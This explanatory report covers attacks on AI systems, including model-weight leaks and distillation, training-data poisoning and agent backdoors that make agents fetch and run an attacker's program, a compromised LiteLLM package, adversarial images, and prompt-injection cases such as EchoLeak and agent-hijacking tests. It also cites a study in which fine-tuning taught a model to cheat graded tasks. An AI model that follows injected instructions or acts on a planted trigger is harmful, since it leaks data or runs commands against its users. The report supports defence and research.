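By 2024, RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cites Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Meta had been giving LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Because both companies had already shared the model files with outsiders, limiting traffic from their data centres would not have prevented the leaks.

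The distillation campaigns of 2026 don't add to this count, because the accusations are about collecting models' answers, not taking their weights. The count is a poor guide to how often theft happens. LLaMA's leak became public because someone posted the file for anyone to download, but a state that stole a model for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

### Do limits on queries work?

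Providers commonly limit how many requests one account can make, but the Alibaba figures suggest why this isn't enough. The 28.8 million exchanges, spread over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, averaged about 26 a day per account, which is fewer than many office workers send. A limit low enough to stop that would make the product useless. Carlini and colleagues expected the same problem with limiting the queries used to calculate a model's weights, since an attacker can spread them over many accounts.

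Providers therefore have to look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is innocent on its own but not when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. NSA, CISA and FBI suggest watching for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage, and comparing records with cloud companies and resellers, since each company sees only part of a campaign.

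This seems to help. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its newer safeguards have cut the data distillers obtain by 90% to 99%, and that it often closes accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. But Anthropic can only count the distillation it detects, so an unnoticed campaign would make the figure look better. The sources behind the Astra story also said that the restrictions had pushed the Chinese labs towards OpenAI, whose defences they thought were looser. If so, some of the distillation that Anthropic prevented moved to OpenAI. A distiller who buys old conversations from genuine customers will also leave no pattern to detect.

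The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. This is riskier than closing an account. A hospital that sends thousands of similar requests to summarise charts could look like a distiller. If the provider wrongly suspects it, doctors would receive slightly worse summaries with no warning. A provider that uses this method should be very sure of its suspicions and should never use it on medical customers.

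### Watermarks and fingerprints

Watermarks and fingerprints may help an owner prove that a model was copied, but they don't prevent copying. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's answers. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two random-looking halves before each token, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can count how many tokens come from the favoured halves. Ordinary text of 200 tokens would have about 100, and the chance of it having 130 or more is less than one in 50,000.

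In experiments, models trained on watermarked text have picked up a faint version of the pattern, so the owner might find it in a distilled copy. The signal weakens if the distiller rewrites the answers, mixes them with other data or trains only on the ones that pass a test. Watermarking also works badly for code and mathematics, where often only one next token is correct and the model cannot favour another. These are allegedly among the skills distillers want most. Watermarking every customer's answers may also slightly reduce their quality.

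A model fingerprint identifies the model itself. (Anthropic's "behavioral fingerprinting" instead recognises suspicious traffic.) An owner can plant a fingerprint by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret prompt, such as naming a particular river in response to a nonsense word. If a competitor's model gives the same reply, it is very probably a copy. Further fine-tuning can erase this behavior, and a distilled model is unlikely to have learned it, because the distiller never sent the secret prompt.

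The geometry Carlini described can serve as a model's fingerprint. A model's scores all lie in a space determined by its final layer, and two models trained separately will have different spaces. An owner who suspects that a rival is running a stolen file could collect enough scores from the rival's model and check whether they lie in the space of the original. The rival can prevent this check by hiding the scores, much as OpenAI and Google did to protect their own models. Even if the scores are visible, the check would not detect a distilled copy, because it has its own final layer.

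Fingerprints are thus better evidence of a stolen model file than of copied abilities. For distillation, the account records are usually stronger evidence than anything in the finished model. Similar answers are weak evidence of copying because the web is full of text written by chatbots, and a model may pick up another model's common phrases, or even its name, simply from training on that text.

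## Poisoned training data and tampered components

An attacker can poison a model by inserting or altering training data, and can thereby control what the model does for its users, whereas stealing a copy leaves the original unchanged. An attacker can also tamper with a finished component, such as a weight file or a software package, without influencing the original training.

### What an attacker can achieve with poison

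The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make a model worse at everything. If someone shuffled the diagnoses in the imaginary hospital's old letters before fine-tuning, the assistant would become less reliable for every patient. The attacker would have to alter many letters, because the accurate ones would offset the false ones. The hospital would also have a good chance of noticing, since the assistant would do badly on ordinary tests.

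ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* contrasts this with targeted poisoning, in which the attacker chooses the outputs. For example, an attacker might plant notes that make the assistant recommend a particular drug for a rare disease. If one letter in 1,000 concerns that disease, the assistant could be wrong about it every time and lose only 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy. Other poisoned data makes a model more likely to leak its training data.

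A backdoor is harder to notice because the bad behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as an odd phrase that no real patient would write. Backdoors can also need surprisingly little poisoned data. The many normal drug doses in the hospital's genuine letters would counteract a few false ones, but none of those letters contains the trigger, so they don't counteract what the model learns about it from the poisoned data.

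### From a web comment to a training set

Developers collect much of their pre-training text from the public web, where anyone can write, but a page has to pass several stages before a model learns from it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's page would get through these stages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. They replaced existing comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages and posted nothing on real websites. They then processed the pages with the public tools used to build Dolma 3, the training data for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

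| Stage | What has to happen | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Posting | The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Text extraction | Software removes menus and other clutter but keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| Simple rules | The page avoids faults such as too much repetition | 28.8% |
| Language | Software recognises the page as English | 40.4% |
| Quality | A classifier gives the page a high enough score | 47.1% |

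Multiplying these shares gives about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages with comments. The true numbers are probably higher, because moderators and spam filters would stop some comments. They may also vary between developers, who may filter differently.

The filters assess whole pages, so a good article can help a short poisoned comment below it pass. Poisoned comments passed the last three stages 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the comments they replaced. Advertisements didn't work for the attacker, because the crawler normally doesn't save their text.

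Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In a test by Graf and colleagues, this removed repeated instructions and gibberish but left about two-thirds of false claims.

Poisoned pre-training data affects the finished assistant only if its effect persists through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model preferred the attacker's company in 71.5% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the figures were 54.0% for the poisoned model and 51.3% for the clean one. Fine-tuning removed a larger share of the effect in large models than in small ones.

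### The 250-document result

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research institute for AI) challenged the common assumption that attackers must poison a fixed share of a large model's training data. Earlier experiments had poisoned a fixed share, often 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) instead kept the number of poisoned documents fixed.

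Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data. In the main comparison, each model had about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and then random words. The researchers wanted the models to write normally until they encountered the trigger and then produce gibberish.

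Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents.

In fine-tuning, which is closer to the hospital's situation, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to how well the attack worked. Ten years of genuine letters may therefore not protect the hospital's model from a few hundred false ones.

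ITPro's subheading says that fewer than 300 poisoned files can "mislead" a language model, which goes beyond the pre-training result. The backdoor in that result produced gibberish, which is fairly harmless because any reader can see that something is wrong. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether this backdoor survives the training that produces an assistant. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. They left more complex behaviour, such as harmful actions by an agent, to future research.

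### A backdoor that runs commands

A year later, researchers at Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere tested such an action in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They built agents that turn a user's request into a command for a computer to run. When the trigger was present, the backdoor would make the agent write a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could later replace that program without changing the model again.

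Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then trained the models only on clean data, first with examples of good answers, then with pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with practice on tasks that software could mark.

One trigger was a string of characters that doesn't occur in normal text, so an attacker would have to put it where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a company's name, which someone at that company might type without any help from the attacker. The table shows how often the finished agents produced the malicious command, in percent.

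| Model size | File path, any of 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

The headline figure of 92.7% counts a request as a success if any of 32 attempts contains the command. Hu and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a widely used agent will encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The 50.9% figure better reflects the risk to someone who makes a single request. If every request were equally vulnerable, the rare string's 1.8% success rate per attempt would give about 44% over 32 attempts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must be concentrated in certain requests.

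These results come from poison that stated a false rule in ordinary prose, as a technical note might. An older method, which imitates conversations between a user and an agent, reached only 3.2% with the file path in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that prose teaches the model a supposed fact it can apply in new situations, while imitated conversations teach a pattern that later training easily overwrites. The prose poison is also harder to filter out because it looks like normal documentation.

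Ordinary tests didn't reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one, and they never produced the command on a standard set of requests without the trigger. Testing a model before its later training could also miss the poisoning. With the file path, one 4-billion-parameter model produced the command for only 1.3% of requests right after pre-training, but all three models of that size did so for at least 87.9% by the end of training. Hu and colleagues think the early rate was low because the models hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests.

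There are several reasons for caution:

- They added the poison to data that someone else had already filtered, so the experiment doesn't show how much of it would get through.
- The agents were weak. On ordinary requests, the largest gave exactly the expected command only about 12% of the time.
- The requests with the file path asked the agent to set something up, for which a download is a natural answer. The tests of the rare string excluded such requests, which may explain part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%.
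- The controls did not include the same setup requests with another company's name in the path, so it is unclear how much the backdoor depended on that name.

### Does the count or the share matter?

The two findings, 250 documents and 0.1% of the data, are compatible. In the main experiment by Hu and colleagues, the number of poisoned documents can't be separated from their share of the data, because all the models trained on the same 100 billion tokens and 0.1% always meant about 500,000 documents. Souly and colleagues could separate the two because they kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while varying the amount of clean data.

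| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Gibberish | One particular command |
| Largest model | 13 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
| Main dose of poison | 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens | About 500,000 documents, 100 million tokens |
| When they tested the backdoor | During and after pre-training | After each stage, including clean later training |
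| Measure of success | Average rise in perplexity | Command in any of 32 attempts |

Training a model to produce gibberish is easy because any random words will do. The command works only if the agent reproduces the attacker's address exactly, in a format that did not appear in the poisoned data, so it's not surprising that it takes more training.

The attack by Hu and colleagues also failed every time with 250 documents, but their documents averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 for Souly and colleagues. Their test with 2,500 documents, or 500,000 tokens, is a fairer comparison. In that test, with the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4% of requests, and in 0.07% of single attempts. With 50,000 documents, the share of requests that produced the command at least once was only 0.8%. Hu and colleagues ran each of these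 tests once, so the results are too noisy to show the minimum amount of poisoned data an attack needs.

The number of documents needed for a given behaviour may therefore stay roughly constant as models grow, but be much larger for complicated behaviour that has to survive later training. Nobody has yet shown this for the agent backdoor, and it greatly affects how much an attacker would have to post. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens. A fixed count of 500,000 short documents would be less than 0.001% of the data. At the survival rates that Graf and colleagues measured, the attacker would have to post about 13 million comments, which a well-funded group might manage. If the attacker instead needs 0.1% of the data, that is 75 million documents and almost 2 billion comments.

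It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. The agent backdoor was stronger in larger models, but the bias towards one company faded more in larger models after fine-tuning. Perhaps later training is more likely to correct an opinion about well-known companies than a rule about something that training never covers. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell, and all the models were much smaller than today's leading ones.

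### Tampered models

The hospital didn't pre-train its own model, so it inherits whatever is in the weights it downloaded. Someone could fine-tune a popular model on poisoned examples and publish the result under a similar name. According to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned fine-tuning datasets and saved copies of models can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

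Modified models are common. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, the main model-sharing site, have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered them to stop refusing requests. A user can't check such a model by comparing its weights with the original's, because they differ by design.

The weight file itself can also be dangerous. Some older file formats can contain code that runs when someone loads the model. Newer formats such as safetensors store only numbers and their labels, which prevents this attack but not a backdoor in the numbers.

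### The LiteLLM compromise

Attackers also target the ordinary software around models. LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets programs switch between AI services, so it often has access to the secret keys for several of them. On 21 October 2026, an attacker published a malicious version that stole passwords and keys. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, gives this sequence:

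1. In May, the company behind LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. It removed the file but didn't cancel the key.
2. In October, the attacker used the key to obtain a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories.
3. The attacker published the malicious version on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. It remained there for about two hours, and Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads.
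4. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could run at the victims' expense.

The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even if the program being run did not use LiteLLM, as Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*. The number of victims is unknown. Download counts could overstate it because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, and no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin reported on 26 October.

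It was LiteLLM's second compromise of the year. In March, a criminal group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions, which were available for about 40 minutes, according to Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates*. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that five days earlier, the group had compromised Trivy, a tool that checks software for security problems. Trivy's owner had replaced its credentials after an earlier attack but hadn't cancelled all the old ones at the same time, so the attacker may have used one that still worked to steal the new ones.

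### Signatures and provenance records

A digital signature lets the hospital check that a file hasn't changed since its publisher signed it. As in attestation, the check compares cryptographic fingerprints, so it fails if even one weight has changed.

A valid signature doesn't show that a package is safe. LiteLLM says its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version in October, so a customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong. Requiring approval for each release didn't stop the attack either, because the attackers used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026). An approval requirement helps only if an attacker who can submit a release can't also approve it.

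Waiting a few days before installing a new version would have helped the hospital more, because both sets of malicious packages disappeared within hours. The hospital would need an exception for urgent security fixes, and attackers could try to exploit that exception.

A provenance record shows where a component came from and who changed it. For the hospital's training data, it would list the source of each letter, every later edit and the account that made the edit. The record could help staff find all the letters that a dishonest contractor added or edited, and every version of the assistant trained on them, before restoring a clean version.

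Records for web data are less informative, because the record for a poisoned comment would include the address of a respectable website but probably not who wrote it. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. They also suggest comparing copies of a page from different dates and treating newly added comments as riskier. These measures would discard some useful text, such as good answers on forums.

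Some datasets list web addresses instead of storing the text. If an address expires, an attacker can buy it and change what later developers download. A fingerprint of the original text would reveal this change, but not poison that was there from the start.

### Filtering the data

Even an imperfect filter can help. If it removes 90% of the poison, the attacker has to supply ten times as much, and if it removes 99%, a hundred times as much. False alarms also do less harm here than in membership inference, because a developer can throw away 0.1% of its clean web pages with little effect.

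Several developers publish their filtering software, so an attacker can test poisoned documents on it and keep the ones that pass. A filter that removed 99% of poisoned documents in the past may therefore remove a much smaller share of new ones.

Poisoned data can also seem harmless when a dataset is tested on its own. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned a small model on examples of cheating at graded tasks, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The model gave misaligned responses about 7% of the time, much like the model before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned on a mix of the same kind of examples and four times as many clean ones, which had a normal instruction. The rate rose to 16% when the model was given the grading-script instruction, but didn't change with the normal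 one.

Their explanation is that in the poisoned examples, the special instruction and the graded task always occur together, so the model associates the cheating with the task and doesn't cheat in other situations. When clean examples show the same kind of task without cheating, the model associates the bad behaviour with the instruction instead, which then works as a trigger elsewhere. A hospital could therefore test a purchased dataset by training a model on it alone, approve it, and then create a backdoor by adding its own harmless letters. Clarke and colleagues showed this effect only in small models, on datasets they had built for the purpose.

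### Training methods that resist poison

Differential privacy limits the influence of any one training document, so in principle it also limits the effect of a poisoned one. But ε adds up across an attacker's documents. At ε = 2 for each document, 250 documents have a combined ε of 500, which is effectively no limit. To keep the combined ε at 2, the developer would need ε = 0.008 for each document, and the noise this requires would probably ruin the model.

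Splitting the data among 20 models, which can make erasure requests easier to fulfil, might offer better protection. The developer would divide the documents at random and have the models vote on each answer. Each model would then receive about 12 of 250 poisoned documents, and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few for their gibberish backdoor. An attacker who needed 250 in each model would have to plant about 5,000. Apart from the extra cost, the main drawback is that voting works better for choosing a diagnosis code than for writing a letter.

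More training on clean data takes the least extra effort, since developers do it anyway. It weakened the language-switching backdoor slowly and the strongest agent backdoor hardly at all. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of later clean training and 92.7% after the last.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

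There are too many possible triggers for testers to try them all. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token triggers, and checking them at a million tests a second would take about 107 years. Researchers have more efficient search methods, but they usually need some idea of the bad behaviour to use them, and a trigger that is an ordinary file path won't look suspicious even if they find it.

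Another approach is to examine the numbers inside the model as it runs. Earlier research at Anthropic suggested that a simple probe, which looks for a particular pattern in those numbers, can detect some backdoored models. Harabor and colleagues tested whether they could use such a pattern to switch a backdoor off. In 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, they shifted the internal numbers in the direction the probe identified, but this worked no better than shifting them in random directions. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but a defender normally doesn't know the trigger. These results don't show that probes fail at detection, which is a different task. The team also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that shifting the numbers does to a model's written answers.

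Because no method reliably finds a backdoor, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before it takes them, whatever caused them. Software can block unknown downloads, run commands in an isolated environment or ask a person to approve risky ones. These checks suit attacks that have to end in a recognisable command. They would help the hospital less if a backdoor made its assistant write 50 milligrams instead of 5 in a discharge letter, because someone would have to compare the dose with the chart to notice the error.

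## Manipulated inputs to deployed models

An attacker who can't change a model's training data or weights may still be able to choose its inputs. A slightly altered image can make a classifier give the wrong answer, and a sentence hidden in a document can make a language model do something its user never asked for. Unlike backdoor triggers, these attacks work on models that nobody has tampered with.

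### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model produce a wrong output. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

Suppose the imaginary hospital also has a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into "normal" and "needs review". To fool it, an attacker looks for the change d that solves this problem:

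maximise L(f(x + d), y), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ b

- x is the original image, as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1.
- y is the correct label.
- d is a list of changes, one for each pixel.
- f is the classifier, whose weights stay fixed.
- L is the loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability.
- ‖d‖ is the size of the change. One common measure is the largest change to any single pixel.
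- b is the largest size allowed, usually small enough that a person wouldn't notice.

Training uses gradients to find changes to the weights that reduce the loss, and the attacker uses the same calculation to find changes to the pixels that increase it. A typical attack shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, caps each pixel's change at b, and repeats these steps until the model's predicted label changes.

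Such small changes can work because there are so many pixels. A very simple classifier might multiply each of 50,000 pixels by either 0.05 or −0.05 and add up the results. Changing one pixel by 0.01 alters the total by only 0.0005. Changing all of them by 0.01, each in the right direction, alters it by 25. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically alter the total by about 0.1. A classifier that copes well with noise from an X-ray machine can therefore still fail against an attacker.

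Calculating the gradient requires the weights. An attacker who can only query the model can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the image and watching the outputs, or can prepare the image on a similar model, since adversarial examples often work on more than one model.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. For each batch of images, the program first searches for the most harmful permitted changes, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. In symbols, it chooses the weights θ that

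minimise the average of [ the maximum of L(f_θ(x + d), y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ b ]

where the average is over the training examples. The search makes this expensive. If it takes ten steps, each update to the weights needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. The resulting model also tends to be less accurate on ordinary images, and it may reveal more about its training data.

On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for these defences, the leading 2024 entry for CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs in ten categories) correctly classified about 94% of unaltered images. It classified about 74% correctly when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 levels. An ordinary classifier gets about 99% of the unaltered images right and almost none of the attacked ones, so adversarial training helps a great deal. But the model still failed on about a quarter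 of the attacked images, even though the defender knew in advance what kind of change to expect. Training against small changes in colour values may not help much against a rotated image or a sticker.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training does not prove that a stronger search for inputs that fool the model would fail, but randomised smoothing does provide a guarantee for small changes. The method makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It then runs the classifier on all the copies and returns the most common label.

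Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. No change shorter than R can alter the result, where

R = σ/2 × [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which gives the point on a standard bell curve that has a given share of the area to its left. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) ≈ −1.28, so

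R ≈ 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64

The guarantee works because altering the image by a distance s moves the cloud of noisy copies by s, and the new cloud still overlaps the old one. In the worst case, pA falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − s/σ) and pB rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + s/σ). In the example, both reach 50% when s is 0.64, so the original class remains the most probable after any smaller change.

A radius of 0.64 is small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and spreading a change of that length evenly across them would alter each by less than half of one brightness level. A sticker covering 50 by 50 pixels that changed every value by half its range would have a length of about 43, far outside the guarantee. Rotating the image by a few degrees could also exceed the radius, although a person would hardly notice.

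The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same, so if the classifier calls a diseased lung normal, smoothing can certify that mistake. The hospital would have to estimate pA and pB from a sample of noisy copies, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. This may require running the classifier thousands of times for one image. More noise increases R for given probabilities, but it makes the images harder to classify, which lowers pA.

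By 2022, researchers could certify the correct answer at a radius of 0.5 for about 71% of test photographs in ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories. That is impressive for a mathematical guarantee, but the remaining photographs were either misclassified or could not be certified at that radius.

Neither method transfers easily to language models. A sentence has no obvious equivalent to making a pixel 1% brighter, and the attacker may not need a subtle change, because the user may never read the document that contains it.

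### Why language models follow the wrong instructions

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's. The attacker can type the text into the chat (direct prompt injection) or put it in something the model will read later, such as a web page, an email or a referral letter (indirect prompt injection).

The hospital's assistant receives its instructions and the retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens. The software can mark where each part begins, and the model learns in training to treat the parts differently, but nothing in its calculations forces it to. Each token it generates depends on the whole sequence, including any sentence a stranger wrote in those documents.

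Ordinary documents make the distinction even harder because they contain legitimate instructions. A referral letter may include a request to repeat a blood test in two weeks. The assistant should mention that request in a summary but shouldn't necessarily order the test. Whether a sentence is a command therefore depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, as well as on its wording.

An injected instruction can also waste computing resources, but the most serious documented cases involve data leaks and unauthorised actions.

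### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one email sent to an employee could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data. Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain that if Copilot later retrieved the attacker's email while answering a question, the instructions in it entered the same prompt as internal documents. Those instructions could then shape the answer so that the employee's software, when displaying it, sent confidential details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

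The attack first broke integrity, because an outsider steered Copilot's output, and this led to the loss of confidentiality. The attacker had no permission to read the organisation's files, but Copilot could read whatever the employee could. Aim called this kind of flaw an "LLM scope violation".

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to install anything. Both companies published details on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers, so the "real-world" exploit in the paper's subtitle was a demonstration by researchers on a real product.

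Reddy and Gujral also describe later changes that remove some links and images from incoming content and reportedly let organisations restrict Copilot's use of outside emails. This restriction may exclude information an employee needs. That would be a severe problem for the hospital, because most referral letters come from outside.

### NIST's agent-hijacking evaluation

Agent hijacking is indirect prompt injection against a system that can act. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests on agents that ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the previous October. The testers used AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, workplace messaging and banking. In each scenario, the agent received a legitimate task and came across data containing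 instructions for a malicious one. The attack succeeded if the agent completed the malicious task.

Testing defences only against fixed attacks makes them look stronger than they are. The strongest existing attack on one model succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on one set of office tasks and measured success on another, so the 81% was not just the result of tailoring attacks to the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in three other environments.

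CAISI also looked at five malicious tasks separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files for ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so some tasks must have been much harder for the attacker than others. Downloading and running a malicious program was among the easier tasks and is one of the most damaging, because it can give the attacker control of the user's computer. CAISI does not report any added filters or other safeguards around the agents in these tests.

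In a later contest with more models and attackers, over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and hijacked each of them at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Failure rates differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on less robust ones too, but the reverse was less common. An organisation with a less robust model may therefore be vulnerable to attacks developed for a more robust one.

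### What the 2026 system cards report

A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards. Attack success rates in the 2026 cards vary greatly with the setting and the number of attempts. The table gives Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, as reported by VentureBeat.

| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
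|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | Not given |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% | Not given |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |

The newer model's coding figure may be higher because the test was harder, since the attacker adapted to the model's responses. In web browsing, professional testers hijacked Opus 4.8 about 31% of the time before safeguards were applied.

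Claude Opus 5, released in July, did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on the model's browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks it will face, the true success rate could still be about 2%, and real attackers do not choose their attacks at random.

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded in 20.0% of cases within 15 attempts. The quoted passage does not specify what safeguards were in place, so these figures can't be reliably compared with the "with safeguards" column above.

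Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to that date on the external benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. However, without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Resisting hidden instructions and refusing harmful requests are different abilities, and a developer can improve one while the other gets worse.

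According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust against indirect injection and 99.99% robust against direct injection. Readers can't meaningfully compare the 2.87% indirect-injection failure rate with Anthropic's 2.0% without knowing the number of attempts and the safeguards used in each test.

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, offers a more independent comparison. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Anthropic's models were almost as resistant as Google's. Models with downloadable weights were generally more vulnerable. The hospital runs a downloaded model, so it can't assume that Google's or Anthropic's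 low rates apply to its assistant.

### Training the model and filtering its inputs

Developers can train a model to give an operator's instructions priority over text in a document. As with adversarial training for images, the training examples should include strong attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the company automated the search for such attacks by training another model to find weaknesses, then used that model to make others more robust. One reason for the project was that OpenAI's latest models already did so well on the usual tests that the tests could no longer measure much improvement.

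Training is convenient for the hospital because it doesn't restrict what the assistant can do. The recent fall in attack rates suggests that training can help a great deal, although developers often change their models and safeguards together, which makes the effect of each hard to measure. Training still doesn't guarantee that attacks will fail. In December 2025, OpenAI admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

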